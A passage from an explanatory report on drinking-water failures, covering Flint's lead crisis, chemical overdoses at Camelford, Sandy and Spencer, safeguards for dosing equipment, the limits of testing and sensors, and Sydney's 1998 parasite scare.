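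Christchurch began chlorinating in 2018 while it improved its well heads, but its council still hoped to return to untreated water. Havelock North's experience casts doubt on the case for an exemption, whose supporters argue that deep groundwater and well-maintained bores make chlorine unnecessary. Havelock North's supplier also believed its source was protected, and had test results that seemed to confirm it.

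Small suppliers have a better argument about cost, because a handful of households must share the price of equipment, testing and paperwork. Mergers could have spread some of these costs. In 2022 Parliament passed a law to move council water services into a few large organisations, but a new government repealed it in early 2024, before those organisations had taken over. The Local Government (Water Services) Act 2025 then removed the smallest shared household supplies from the regulator's oversight. An outbreak in one of these supplies would affect few people, but a contaminated bore is as dangerous to each of them as it is to someone in a town.

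## Corrosion control: Flint, 2014–2015

In Flint, Michigan, a city of nearly 100,000 people, lead got into the water after it left the treatment plant, whereas in Havelock North bacteria got in at the source. In April 2014 Flint switched to a more corrosive water source and did not add a corrosion inhibitor. Over the next 18 months, the water met the lead standard as it left the plant but dissolved and dislodged lead from the pipes on its way to people's taps.

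### How a change of water releases lead

Orthophosphate combines with lead at the pipe wall to form a protective layer of poorly soluble lead phosphate minerals. In a laboratory test on supposedly lead-free plumbing, described in *Evaluation of Lead Release in a Simulated Lead-Free Premise Plumbing System*, adding orthophosphate raised the share of samples below 10 parts per billion (ppb, equivalent to micrograms per litre) of lead from 40% to 77%.

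A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *‘Missing lead’ in Flint water pipes confirms cause of crisis* (2017) compared the loss of this layer to Coke dissolving the tarnish on an old penny.

The balance between chloride and sulphate matters most where lead touches copper, as in a soldered joint. The two metals and the water form a weak battery, and the lead corrodes. Sulphate tends to combine with the lead into a solid that stays on the surface, whereas chloride helps keep the lead dissolved. Engineers therefore divide the chloride concentration by the sulphate concentration and treat a ratio above about 0.5 as a warning.

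| | Detroit water, before the switch | Flint River water, after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride (mg/L) | 11.4 | 92 |
| Sulphate (mg/L) | 25.2 | 41 |
| Chloride ÷ sulphate | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| Orthophosphate (mg/L as phosphorus) | 0.35 | None |

The concentrations come from *Synergistic Impacts of Corrosive Water and Interrupted Corrosion Control*, a 2015 research proposal by Edwards, Pruden and Falkinham. The proposal gives the second ratio as 1.6, which does not match its own concentrations. *Evaluating Water Lead Levels During the Flint Water Crisis*, by Pieper, Martin and colleagues, gives 2.04. All three figures are far above the warning level. The river water contained more sulphate than Detroit's, which should have helped, but it also contained eight times as much chloride.

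Some of that chloride came from the treatment plant. Pieper and colleagues explain that operators replaced a sulphate-based coagulant with a chloride-based one to reduce disinfection by-products. Like Milwaukee, which had changed its coagulant to protect its pipes, Flint had a sensible reason for the switch, but it made the water more corrosive to lead.

*Flint River water 19x more corrosive than Detroit water for lead solder* (2015) reports a Virginia Tech test in which river water leached 19 times as much lead from solder as Detroit's water did. According to one account of the test, adding orthophosphate did not seem to help, because the water contained so much chloride. Marc Edwards, who led the Virginia Tech team, says in Scientific American's *What Really Happened to the Water in Flint, Michigan?* that orthophosphate would have cost $100 a day. It would probably have protected the lead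 pipes, but it might not have solved the whole problem, since it did not seem to help with solder.

The best evidence that the old layer broke up comes from tap samples taken in August 2015. Pieper and colleagues found phosphate in 99% of the samples that residents took before running the tap, although nobody had added any for more than 15 months. Water from a building close to the plant had no detectable phosphate, so most of the phosphate in the residents' samples must have come from the pipes. Samples with more phosphate also tended to contain more lead.

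### Eighteen months on river water

In 2011 Michigan's governor, Rick Snyder, declared a financial emergency in Flint. He appointed a series of emergency managers, who took over the powers of the city's elected officials. The city was planning to join a new pipeline from Lake Huron, but its water contract with Detroit would end before the pipeline was ready. Detroit offered to negotiate a short-term contract, according to a 2016 court brief by Concerned Pastors for Social Action and other groups. The emergency manager declined and chose the Flint River as the city's water source to save money.

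Flint's own plant had not treated the city's everyday supply since 1967. Eight days before the city switched to river water, the plant's water quality manager told the state regulator that distributing it so soon would be against his direction.

The Michigan Department of Environmental Quality did not require Flint to use a corrosion inhibitor. It told the city to test tap water for lead over two six-month periods to find out whether it needed one. The 1991 federal Lead and Copper Rule had let large systems go without corrosion control if two rounds of tests showed no more than 5 ppb of lead. But the EPA's regional office concluded that a system already using corrosion control had to maintain it when it changed its water source, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Weaknesses Delayed Response to Flint Water Crisis* (2018).

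Even under the state's reading of the rule, Flint failed the first round of lead sampling, reported in January 2015, with a result of 6 ppb. The regulator still asked for the second round, which gave 11 ppb.

Other problems appeared sooner. The new water corroded iron mains as well as lead, and rusting iron uses up chlorine. In August 2014 tests found *E. coli*, and the city told residents to boil their water and added more chlorine. By December trihalomethanes, a group of chlorination by-products, had exceeded their limit. Operators then changed the coagulant to reduce these by-products, but the change raised the chloride level. They responded to each broken limit in turn while the corrosion continued.

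General Motors found that the water was corroding parts on its assembly line and began bringing in other water, which cost the city $400,000 in revenue. The damaged parts were direct evidence of corrosion, independent of any lead samples. Residents also complained of rashes and discoloured, foul-smelling water. *The Effects of the Flint water crisis on the educational outcomes* recounts that officials insisted the water was safe and that the mayor drank it on local television.

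In January 2015 Detroit offered to reconnect Flint to its water system and waive a $4 million fee, but Flint declined. In March the city council voted to stop using the river, but the emergency manager refused to approve the vote. In April the terms of a state loan effectively barred Flint from returning to Detroit water without the state's permission.

Tests of tap water at the home of LeeAnne Walters, a Flint resident, found 104 ppb of lead in February 2015 and 397 ppb in March. Officials blamed the plumbing inside her house, but it was plastic. Researchers later took 30 samples over 25 minutes at her kitchen tap, and these averaged more than 2,000 ppb. In May, after her house was disconnected from the old service line, the lead fell below 15 ppb, the federal action level, which strongly suggests that the service line was the source.

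Miguel Del Toral, a scientist in the EPA's regional office, asked the state regulator what corrosion control Flint was using. The regulator told the EPA in February that the city had an optimised programme, but admitted in April that the city had none. In June Del Toral described the danger in an interim report, which soon became public. A senior colleague assured the head of the regional office that an agreement with the state was close, and the EPA took no formal action.

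In August 2015, Virginia Tech researchers and Flint residents organised their own sampling, and a blood-lead study followed in September. The city issued a lead advisory on 25 September and returned to Detroit water on 16 October, but by then the pipes had lost much of their protection. Flint started adding extra orthophosphate in December, and lead did not fall below the action level until late 2016.

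### How official sampling missed the lead

The plant had no sensor for lead at people's taps, so the official lead results depended on which homes the city sampled and how residents filled the bottles. The lack of such a sensor also limits what automation could have detected.

The Lead and Copper Rule judges a city by its 90th percentile, the level that 90% of samples do not exceed. Suppose that ten homes have these lead levels, in ppb:

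1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 20, 90

The 90th percentile is the ninth value, 20 ppb, so the city exceeds the action level of 15 and has to act. Now suppose that the city replaces the home at 20 ppb with one that has a copper service line and a reading of 2:

1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 90

The ninth value is now 8 ppb, so the city passes. The water in every original home is unchanged, including the home at 90 ppb. That reading could be 9,000 ppb without changing the result, because the rule is used to assess how well treatment works across a city, not whether each home's water is safe.

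To prevent this kind of substitution, the rule requires at least half the samples to come from homes with lead service lines. If there are too few such homes, all of them must be sampled. Flint could not do this reliably because it did not know where its lead service lines were. Its records were on 45,000 index cards. When the EPA demanded an inventory in 2016, the city sent one that was incomplete and inaccurate.

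The city also told residents to run their taps for five minutes the night before taking a sample. This practice, called pre-flushing, clears out loose particles and water that has been sitting in contact with lead, so the sample contains less lead than the household may normally drink. Del Toral warned that it was biasing the results downwards. The regulator said it would not change the procedure until new state regulations came out.

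The state also had Flint drop two high samples from the second round, one of them the 104 ppb sample from Walters's home. The official reason for excluding hers was that the house had a water filter. With both included, the 90th percentile would have been above 15 ppb, and the city would have had to warn the public that summer.

Pieper and colleagues report the results of independent sampling. Residents returned 277 of 300 kits, and 268 samples were valid. The 90th percentile for lead was 26.8 ppb, compared with 11 ppb in the official results. The sample was not random because residents volunteered, but this probably made the result too low, since only 12% of the homes were known to have lead service lines. When the team constructed groups in which half the homes had known lead service lines, the 90th percentile averaged 31.7 ppb.

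The survey also exposed a weakness in the rule. Official samples used the first litre from the tap, most of which has been standing in the household plumbing. Water from the service line arrives later. In 13% of homes, lead was higher after the tap had run for about a minute than in the first litre. The highest first-litre result was 158 ppb, but one home reached 1,051 ppb after a minute.

### The outbreak of Legionnaires' disease

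*Legionella* bacteria grow in building plumbing, and people catch Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia, by breathing in contaminated droplets, such as from a shower. The Flint area had about 90 cases and 12 deaths in 2014 and 2015. In October 2014 the county health department was already asking whether the water supply was responsible, but neither the department nor the state told the public promptly.

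The main argument for blaming the river water is that corroding iron used up the chlorine that normally restrains the bacteria. Released iron can also help them grow. Edwards and colleagues predicted in August 2015 that these effects would occur in people's homes. The state health department pointed instead to a Flint hospital, where many of the patients had been before they became ill. Both explanations could be true, because the hospital used Flint water, and poor conditions in its plumbing could have worsened the effect of low chlorine.

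Laboratory work supports a combination of causes. *Interactive Effects of Copper Pipe, Stagnation, Corrosion Control, and Disinfectant Residual* describes simulations of Flint's water with and without orthophosphate and iron corrosion. All four factors in the title influenced how far *Legionella* declined, so it is hard to attribute a particular patient's infection to any one of them.

The task force Snyder appointed concluded in March 2016 that the river supply "may have contributed" to the outbreak but that the cause was uncertain. It recommended that, after any future change of water source, officials assume that new cases are linked to the change and warn the public. That is a sensible default, since a warning does little harm and the disease can kill.

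### How much lead children absorbed

Mona Hanna-Attisha, a Flint paediatrician, compared children's blood lead levels before and after the switch. The share of children under five with an elevated level, then defined as at least 5 micrograms per decilitre, rose from 2.1% to 4.0%. The regulator at first called the findings "unfortunate" and the wider controversy "near-hysteria", according to *MDEQ Mistakes and Deception Created the Flint Water Crisis* (2015), a commentary by the Virginia Tech team. A week after the study came out, the state's chief medical officer confirmed its results.

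People still disagree about whether to call this a poisoning. *A Case Study of Environmental Injustice* describes a "mass poisoning" of hundreds of children and adults. Hernán Gómez, a toxicologist who has worked in Flint, and Kim Dietrich, a specialist in childhood lead exposure, argued in 2018 that the city's children had not been "poisoned". They pointed out that the average blood lead level had risen by only about 0.1 micrograms per decilitre, and that Flint's children had had much higher levels a decade earlier. They also worried that the word would stigmatise children who would probably be fine.

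The averages are a fair reason not to treat every child in Flint as brain-damaged, but they are weaker evidence that nobody suffered serious harm, because exposure varied enormously. PBS reports that University of Michigan researchers used the lead missing from old service lines to estimate that homes had received 36 ppb of dissolved lead on average, which PBS says is probably too low. A test at one home had found 707 ppb. Blood tests can also miss past exposure, since lead leaves the blood within weeks, and the state tested too few young children. The evidence fits widespread exposure, with dangerous levels in some homes, better than it fits either mass poisoning or a false alarm.

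### What the investigations found

The Flint Water Advisory Task Force's *Final Report* (2016) assigned primary responsibility to the state regulator, which had misread the rule and then tried to discredit people who raised concerns. The governor had chosen the task force's five members, so its readiness to blame the state makes the report more credible. The report was limited, however, because the task force could not compel testimony and an engineering firm that had worked on the switch did not answer its questions.

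The task force also found that emergency managers, not elected officials, had chosen the river. Their job was to repair the city's finances, and they often lacked expertise in other areas such as water treatment. The arrangement made it extremely difficult for residents to change a decision, as the council's overruled vote showed. An elected council might also have chosen the river in 2014 to save money, but it is much less likely to have stayed with it after March 2015.

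Flint's staff were not ready to run the plant full time, and the city had neglected its pipes for years, as Jackson, Mississippi, did. But the task force noted that the staff had relied on bad advice from the regulator. A small utility has few other sources of help in interpreting federal law.

The EPA's Inspector General focused on why the agency did not issue an emergency order until 21 January 2016. Before then, the regional office had received 87 complaints about Flint's water, 30 of which mentioned lead. It generally replied with form letters referring people back to the city or the state, and auditors found no record of a reply to 11 complaints. Regional staff argued that water complaints have little or no correlation with lead. This may be true of a single complaint about colour or smell, but the office had no system for noticing that dozens were coming from one city.

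The EPA had also allowed Michigan to save money by not enforcing some requirements. One covered the form on which utilities explain which homes they sampled for lead. Without that form, the state could not check whether a city had sampled the right homes. The regional office considered such omissions administrative.

The two investigations disagree about how clear the law was. In November 2015 the EPA issued a memo clarifying that large systems must maintain corrosion control and acknowledging that people had interpreted the rule differently. The Inspector General asked the EPA to improve the rule. The task force accepted that parts of the rule were ambiguous but said that Flint's case needed no clarification. The task force's argument is stronger because the city's first test result had already exceeded the 5 ppb limit the state was relying on.

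### Pipes, payments and the federal rule

The groups behind the 2016 court brief reached a settlement in 2017 that required the city and state to replace Flint's lead service lines. In July 2025 the state told the court that the work was finished, with nearly 11,000 pipes replaced. Water quality had recovered much earlier. Pieper and colleagues measured a 90th percentile lead level of 7.9 ppb in the summer of 2017.

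Compensation has taken longer. In 2020 the state and other defendants set up a fund of more than $600 million, mostly for people who were children during the crisis. In October 2026 hundreds of claimants risked losing their share over incomplete paperwork (Carmody, 2026, *Incorrect social security numbers and other issues threaten hundreds of Flint*). In late November thousands were still waiting to learn their award amounts (Carmody, 2026, *Thousands of Flint water settlement claimants may learn award amounts this week*).

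The main criminal cases collapsed after Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that prosecutors could not use a single judge to issue indictments. Attorney General Dana Nessel published a report in August 2026 on the government's failures and the end of the prosecutions (KFYI's *Michigan AG Nessel Releases Flint Water Crisis Report* (2026)).

In October 2024 the EPA issued a stricter lead rule, which requires most American utilities to replace their lead pipes within about ten years. It also lowers the action level from 15 to 10 ppb, starting in late 2027. At homes with lead service lines, utilities will have to test the first and fifth litres and report the higher result, which should catch much of the lead that Flint's samples missed. An earlier revision had already banned pre-flushing.

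The American Water Works Association challenged the 2024 rule, and a federal court heard the case on 30 September 2026, according to NRDC's *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026). NRDC, an environmental group, and the Trump administration are both defending the rule. In August the EPA had finalised guidance on finding and replacing lead pipes, over objections from environmental groups (Willson, *EPA finalizes lead pipe guidance over enviro objections*, 2026).

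## Chemical overdoses from dosing equipment

Flint's pipes released lead because nobody added a corrosion inhibitor, but other utilities have injured people by adding far too much of an ordinary treatment chemical. An overdose can reach homes within hours, and in most of the cases below, residents noticed it before the utility did.

### How a dosing system works and goes wrong

A tanker delivers the chemical to a bulk tank, which may hold several weeks' supply. Many plants move about a day's supply at a time into a smaller day tank. A metering pump draws from the day tank and pushes a small, steady volume through an injection point into the water main. A flow meter on the main sets the pump's rate, and an analyser downstream measures the result, such as the pH or fluoride level.

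The concentration in the water depends on two rates:

concentration (mg/L) = chemical added (mg/s) ÷ water flow (L/s)

To get 0.7 mg/L of fluoride in a flow of 100 L/s, a pump has to add 70 mg of fluoride a second. If the flow falls to 5 L/s and the pump keeps adding fluoride at the same rate, the concentration rises to 70 ÷ 5 = 14 mg/L. That is 20 times the target and 3.5 times the US legal limit of 4 mg/L. A flow meter stuck at 100 L/s would have the same effect. If the water stops but the pump keeps running, concentrated chemical collects in the pipe, and the next customers to open a tap may get it almost undiluted.

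Chemical can also get into the main while the pump is off. If the tank stands higher than the injection point, or the pressure in the main drops low enough to create suction, the liquid can siphon through the idle pump.

Some overdoses happen because an operator types 7 instead of 0.7, or because a supplier delivers a solution twice as strong as usual, so the correct volume contains double the dose. Feedback control can also cause an overdose if a chlorine analyser loses its supply of sample water and reads zero. The controller then keeps raising the dose until the pump reaches its maximum, even though the chlorine residual is still there.

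### Camelford: a delivery into the wrong tank

The Lowermoor works, near Camelford in Cornwall, was largely automatic and usually unstaffed. It supplied an area with about 20,000 people in summer. On 6 July 1988 a relief driver arrived with 20 tonnes of aluminium sulphate solution, the coagulant the works used. He emptied it into the chlorine contact tank instead of the storage tank between 5:03 and 5:40 pm, according to the *Subgroup Report on the Lowermoor Water Pollution Incident* (2013) by the Committee on Toxicity, a British government advisory committee. Marsh notes that the tanks had no labels and that one key opened every lock on the site. Settling and filtration normally remove most of the aluminium, but the contact tank came after both.

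A pH monitor at the contact tank's inlet could send an emergency signal to control rooms in Exeter and Bodmin. Its reading fell sharply to about pH 3.8 at around 5 pm, yet the works kept supplying water. The monitor was also badly placed for this accident, because the driver had poured the chemical in near the outlet and only a little drifted back to the inlet. A pH of 3.8 corresponded to 4 to 8 mg/L of aluminium, but in the committee's computer models the concentration at the outlet peaked at 1,470 to 2,730 mg/L.

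When customers began complaining of unpleasant, sticky water at about 8 pm, the South West Water Authority wrongly blamed the lime equipment for the acidity. The explanation was plausible because a lime pump had failed early that morning, and the pH in the same tank had dropped from 9.7 to 4.6. The authority started flushing the mains into local rivers at about 11 pm, which killed fish.

On the morning of 8 July someone noticed that the level in the aluminium storage tank was low, and the authority realised what had happened. By then nearly all the chemical had left the works. A delivery of 20 tonnes should have raised the level in that tank, so checking the level before and after would have revealed the mistake the same evening.

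The authority's own samples reached 109 mg/L of aluminium. The World Health Organization's guideline was 0.2 mg/L, set to prevent deposits and discoloured water rather than to protect health. Most of the sampling began after the peak had passed. Three laboratories measured 460, 620 and 720 mg/L in a bottle that a farm's owners had filled at 5 am on 7 July. Consultants questioned that sample because of its container and storage time. But the models predicted a peak of 325 to 472 mg/L in water leaving the works, so a maximum of several hundred mg/L is more believable than 109 mg/L. The acidic water also dissolved copper and lead from household plumbing.

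According to BBC News' *Camelford water poisoning*, the authority took 16 days to tell the public what had happened. It received nearly 1,000 complaints, insisted the water was safe and suggested adding orange juice to hide the taste. Residents reported stomach cramps, rashes and mouth ulcers, and some said their hair had turned green.

People still disagree about whether the water did lasting harm. Paul Altmann, a researcher in Oxford, studied 55 residents and reported "considerable damage to cerebral function" that anxiety did not explain (edie's *Oxford study contradicts UK Government findings on aluminium sulphate contamination*). The Committee on Toxicity thought lasting harm was unlikely, mainly because people were exposed to high levels only briefly, but it recommended studying those who had been babies or in the womb at the time. The committee's two local members resigned at the final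 meeting and did not want their names associated with the report.

Carole Cross, who had lived near Camelford, had a rare form of dementia and very high levels of aluminium in her brain when she died in 2004. In 2012 a coroner concluded that there was a "very real possibility" that the contaminated water had contributed to her death, but only a slight possibility that it had caused her death. Research on 60 other brains found no significant correlation between aluminium and the type of damage she had.

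The committee's conclusion fits the evidence better than a claim of widespread brain damage does, but the evidence is poor, partly because of how the authority behaved. The coroner criticised the authority for failing to encourage residents to give blood and urine samples. Without these samples, later researchers could only estimate how much aluminium each person had absorbed.

### Fluoride overdoses in Alaska and Utah

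In May 1992 a fluoride overdose killed one person and made an estimated 296 ill in Hooper Bay, a village in Alaska. A sample from the well contained 150 mg/L of fluoride. Investigators blamed an unreliable control system, a fault that let concentrated fluoride into the well, and a failure to monitor the water and respond to high readings.

Fluoride reached a similar level in Sandy, Utah, in February 2019 (Fluoride Action Network (2019), in *Fluoride Overfeed Incident Needs Health Investigation*, a campaign group's press release). It came from a well the city had not run since 2016. In December 2018 staff replaced the small computer that controlled the well's equipment and left the fluoride pump in manual mode, a calibration setting that lets the pump run while the well is off (Cooper and Wikstrom (2019), in *Investigation Report*, written for the city by a law firm).

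The well also had a flow switch that was supposed to keep the pump off when no water was moving. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *New report investigates causes, response to Sandy over-fluoridation incident last year* (2020), an engineering review found that clearing a communications alarm at the well also cleared the flow-switch alarm, and the pump started. KSL's *Investigation* adds that the flow switch had stuck, and that someone had removed a visual alert for an alarm, for reasons the city could not explain.

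The pump started at about 6 pm on 5 February. A snowstorm closed city offices the next day, and nobody checked the well. At 4:47 pm that day, a resident reported bad-tasting water. A city employee suggested that the cause was the resident's water softener, but the resident did not have one. At about 2 am on 7 February, firefighters answered another complaint and did not smell or taste anything wrong.

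Several more complaints arrived that morning, including one from a family whose baby had been vomiting and whose bathwater looked green. Staff checked the SCADA system and saw that the well had not turned on. That seemed to rule out the well as the cause, but the screen did not show whether the fluoride pump was running. At 1:47 pm the city's compliance officer, Karen Hoagland, went to the well, opened the door, heard the pump running and unplugged it. It had been running for nearly 44 hours, including 21 after the first complaint.

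The SCADA system recorded the weight of the fluoride tank, and investigators later used this record to work out when the pump had started. An alarm that went off when the tank's weight fell while the well was idle would have needed no new sensor and could have alerted staff on the first evening.

One sample contained 104 mg/L of fluoride, and another had nearly 40 times the legal limit of 4 mg/L, according to KSL's *Sandy hit with 3 drinking water violations*. The fluoride was in an acid that corroded pipes, which raised concerns about lead and copper. That afternoon staff flushed the mains and went door to door, but they told only about 24 homes and did not record which ones. The city later removed required warnings from a written notice, including one against drinking the water. On 16 February, with no data confirming that lead and copper were back to normal, the state made the city issue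 a "do not drink" order.

Cooper and Wikstrom concluded that the city had not hidden information from the public but should have warned more people sooner. They rejected the explanation that employees had wanted to avoid a panic. The state began a case against the city's water system but dismissed it in 2021 (Utah Department of Environmental Quality's *Order Adopting ALJ's Recommended Order of Dismissal* (2021)).

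### Caustic water in Massachusetts

Some utilities add sodium hydroxide (lye) to water to raise its pH and control corrosion. Early on 25 April 2007, residents of Spencer, Massachusetts, began calling the police about burning skin and rashes after showering (WBUR, *Spencer Water Contaminated*, 2007). The treatment plant had released too much lye. At least 93 people went to hospital, according to UPI (2007), and officials told residents not to use or touch the water.

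News reports at the time gave the cause only as a malfunction. The state regulator later published a model accident report, MassDEP's *Emergency Report Form 1* (2008), which describes a very similar accident in an invented town. It shows how such an overdose can develop overnight, though it is not evidence of what happened in Spencer. In the example, an operator leaves the sodium hydroxide pump in manual mode after maintenance. The water pumps stop when the storage tank is full, but the chemical pump keeps running. An alarm works, but nobody has connected the device that should phone an operator. The first people to shower in the morning get water with a pH above 12.

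A faulty valve caused a milder case in Oxford, Massachusetts, in June 2021. WaterWorld's *Mass. penalizes Aquarion Water Company for drinking water violation* reports that the utility learned of it from a customer who developed a rash after showering in "slippery" water. The plant had added too much potassium hydroxide, another alkali, which raised the pH in the pipes to 10–11 from a normal 7–7.5. The pH scale is logarithmic, so water at pH 10 is about 1,000 times as alkaline as water at pH 7.

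Nobody appears to publish a systematic count of chemical overdoses, and it is hard to count the people affected by even a single incident. In Sandy, the state estimated that 239 people might have been exposed, the poison centre handled 316 possible cases, and the city knew of 11 (KSL's *Report shows 239 people sickened in Utah fluoride overfeed; investigation continuing*). Some people may appear in more than one of these records. The cases here were serious enough to make the news, so they are poor evidence of how often smaller overdoses happen.

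### Physical limits on the dose

Automatic equipment helped cause several of these accidents. The pump in Sandy started after an alarm reset, the control system in Hooper Bay was unreliable, and a valve in Oxford failed. Engineers can limit the damage with devices that work the same way whether an operator, a conventional controller or a learned system sets the dose.

| Safeguard | What it stops or limits | What can defeat it |
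|---|---|---|
| Day tank | The total amount of chemical that can escape before a refill | Automatic refilling, or very little water to dilute the chemical |
| Flow interlock | A pump running when the water has stopped | A stuck switch, or a manual mode that bypasses the interlock |
| Anti-siphon valve | Chemical draining through an idle pump | Dirt or wear that holds the valve open |
| Pump with a low maximum output | A wrong setpoint, a failed sensor or a faulty controller | Low water flow, or chemical stronger than expected |
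| Independent analyser with automatic shut-off | An overdose from any cause upstream of the analyser | Poor placement, or a slow response |
| Separate fill connections and locks | A delivery into the wrong tank | An unlocked hatch, or a key that fits everything |

A day tank can greatly reduce an overdose, but the smaller overdose can still be unsafe. In the earlier example, a flow of 100 L/s needs about 6 kg of fluoride a day. If a whole day's supply went into one hour's flow, the water would contain about 17 mg/L. A month's supply from a bulk tank, added to the same hour's flow, would bring it to about 500 mg/L.

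At Sandy, a day tank might have made no difference. When staff flushed the well after the accident, it pumped about 190 L/s. Dosing that flow to 0.7 mg/L would take about 11 kg of fluoride a day. The 14 gallons of acid that escaped contained roughly the same amount, assuming the acid was the usual strength, so a full day tank could have supplied the entire overdose. Shutting the valve at the injection point when the well went out of use would have been cheaper and more effective than a day tank. Staff shut it only after they found the pump running.

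A flow interlock is the most direct protection against dosing still water, but it has to work in manual mode too. Cooper and Wikstrom suggested wiring or controlling Sandy's fluoride pump so that it could run only when the well pump was running, except briefly during calibration. MassDEP goes further in its invented example, calling for controls that prevent anyone from leaving a pump in manual mode, and also for tests of alarms and controls every three months. Such tests might have found the stuck switch at Sandy if staff had included idle wells.

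The analyser that triggers a shut-off should be separate from the one that controls the dose. Otherwise a single false low reading can both cause an overdose and hide it. On the day of the Spencer accident, MWRA (2007), a larger Massachusetts water authority, assured its customers that it had backup pH analysers and a control room staffed at all times. It also used feeders that continuously weighed the chemical they added. Weighing shows how much chemical has actually gone into the water, whatever rate the controller set.

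Special fill connections prevent a driver from attaching a hose to the wrong tank. They would not have been enough at Camelford, because the driver poured the coagulant through an inspection cover. A different lock on that cover, or a staff member to meet him, would probably have stopped him. Marsh recommends labels, unique keys and supervised deliveries.

Limiting pump output involves a harder compromise. If the pump in the earlier example could add no more than 105 mg of fluoride a second, no setpoint could raise the dose above 1.05 mg/L at full flow, which is harmless for a short time. But at 5 L/s the same pump could still produce 21 mg/L, so it would need a flow interlock as well. A low limit suits fluoride because the right dose hardly changes and people can safely go without it for a few days. Chlorine and coagulant doses sometimes have to rise several-fold after a storm, and a pump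 with too low a limit could leave the water unsafe, as Walkerton's weak bleach did. For those chemicals, engineers have to set the limit above the largest dose the plant may need and rely more on the analyser to catch smaller overdoses.

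## Laboratory tests, continuous sensors and false alarms

An independent analyser can catch a chemical overdose within minutes, but utilities still test for bacteria and parasites mainly by sending samples to a laboratory. Laboratory tests are slow and can miss contamination, and they can also give false alarms, as sensors do. In 1998, laboratory counts led the authorities in Sydney to tell about three million people to boil their water, but health officials never found anyone who had become ill from it.

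### What a clear sample can show

If contamination lasts three days and is equally likely to start at any time, a utility that samples once a week has a 3/7, or 43%, chance of sampling during it. With monthly sampling the chance is about 10%, and with the 135-day gaps that New Zealand allowed for secure bores it is about 2%. A sample that falls within the three days is taken, on average, a day and a half after the contamination starts. An *E. coli* test takes about another day, so the result arrives, on average, about half a day before the contamination ends.

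A sample taken at the right time can still miss the organisms. If they are scattered at random and a sample contains *m* of them on average, the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − e^(−m). With an average of 0.5 organisms per 100 mL, a standard 100 mL sample has a 39% chance of containing any. A weekly sample has only a 3/7 chance of being taken during this three-day contamination, so its overall chance of detecting it is about 17%. If the organisms are in clumps of ten, the 39% drops to about 5%.

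Parasite tests use much larger samples, but laboratories lose many of the parasites while processing the samples. *Final Report Volume 2* (McClellan, 1998), from the public inquiry into Sydney's water, cites a North American study in which laboratories recovered only about 10% of the parasites researchers had added to water. At that rate, a laboratory testing a 100-litre sample containing 10 oocysts would find one on average, and none 37% of the time.

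A long run of clear samples is better evidence, though still limited. If the water were contaminated half the time, the chance of ten clear weekly samples in a row would be about one in a thousand. But 52 clear weekly samples are statistically compatible with as many as 20 contaminated days a year, even if the test never misses contamination. Compliance samples are therefore useful for finding persistent faults but are weak evidence that today's water is safe.

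### What continuous sensors detect

| Sensor | What it detects | Typical response | Common errors | Hazards it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbidity | Light scattered by particles | Seconds to minutes | Bubbles and dirty optics | Dissolved chemicals, and small numbers of microbes in clear water |
| Particle counter | Number and size of particles, usually from about 2 micrometres | Seconds to minutes | Bubbles, blockages, and undercounting in dirty water | Most single bacteria, all viruses and dissolved chemicals |
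| Chlorine | Remaining disinfectant | A few minutes | Fouled membranes, and changes in pH or sample flow | *Cryptosporidium*, lead, and contamination that uses up little chlorine |
| pH | Acidity or alkalinity | Seconds to minutes | Coated or ageing electrodes | Nearly all microbes, and chemicals that barely change the pH |
| Conductivity | Total dissolved ions | Seconds | Deposits on the electrodes | Microbes, most organic chemicals, and lead at harmful but low levels |

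These response times exclude the time water takes to reach the sensor. A sample tube 30 metres long and 6 millimetres wide holds about 0.85 litres. At half a litre a minute, water takes just under two minutes to pass through. If dirt cuts the flow to a tenth of that, the delay grows to 17 minutes, and the sensor keeps reporting a plausible but outdated value.

Particle counters can reveal a failing filter before turbidity rises, but they can't distinguish an oocyst from a grain of clay of the same size. Conductivity is usually the steadiest of the five measurements. It helps detect when something different, such as seawater or a strong chemical solution, has entered the supply, but it gives almost no information about infection.

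Drift is most dangerous when it makes bad water look normal. If a chlorine analyser's reading drifts upward by 0.02 mg/L a week, after ten weeks it will show 0.5 mg/L when the true residual is 0.3 mg/L. Staff can find this error by comparing the analyser with a hand-held test. A frozen signal is easier to spot because genuine readings fluctuate slightly, so software can flag a perfectly flat line, which is as suspicious as the repeated chlorine readings at Walkerton.

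### Faster tests for microbes

Several methods are faster than growing bacteria overnight. In flow cytometry, an instrument stains cells with a dye that binds to DNA and counts them as they pass through a laser beam. Automated versions can report a total in well under an hour. Another test takes minutes and measures ATP, a molecule that living cells use to store energy. But neither method distinguishes harmful bacteria from the many harmless ones that treated water normally contains. In water with 10,000 cells per millilitre, one *E. coli* per 100 mL is one cell in a million, too few to noticeably change either result.

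More specific tests take longer or have other weaknesses. Some instruments measure the activity of an enzyme that most *E. coli* produce, but a few other organisms also produce it, and very small numbers of bacteria give a weak signal. PCR, which copies and detects the DNA of a chosen organism, takes a few hours. It can also detect DNA from bacteria that chlorine has already killed, so a positive result does not prove that the water is dangerous. These methods cannot yet directly measure, minute by minute, whether water can infect people. They are most useful for deciding when and where to take further samples.

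### Three boil-water notices in Sydney

Sydney Water, a state-owned corporation, got up to 80% of its drinking water from a privately run filtration plant at Prospect. Sydney Water's subsidiary, Australian Water Technologies (AWT), tested the water. *The 1998 Sydney Water Crisis (A)*, a teaching case for public managers (Padula, 2005), reports that Sydney Water began looking for *Cryptosporidium* and *Giardia* in 1996, although national guidelines did not recommend routine testing.

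Staff took routine samples on 15 July 1998 and received the results six days later. One sample contained two oocysts and two *Giardia* cysts (the equivalent of oocysts) per 100 litres. Sydney Water's incident plan classed anything above one per 100 litres of filtered water as a "major incident". But staff and the state health department, NSW Health, considered the levels too low to be a health concern and agreed on more tests. The managing director did not hear about the problem until the evening of 25 July.

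The next day, the laboratory reported 376 oocysts and 3,952 cysts per 100 litres from a street in the city centre. In *Second Interim Report*, McClellan (1998) found that there was no effective response that day. On 27 July, the authorities told people in part of the city centre to boil their water.

By the evening of 29 July, the laboratory had found parasites across a much wider area and in sediment from a tank at Prospect. Sydney Water's executives debated whether to warn everyone who received water from the plant. The chairman, David Hill, wanted the warning to cover only areas where test results supported it. One manager told him they had no results at all from the northern suburbs and should assume those suburbs were affected. NSW Health issued a warning for the whole Prospect area, but Sydney Water tried to withdraw it and issued a narrower one.

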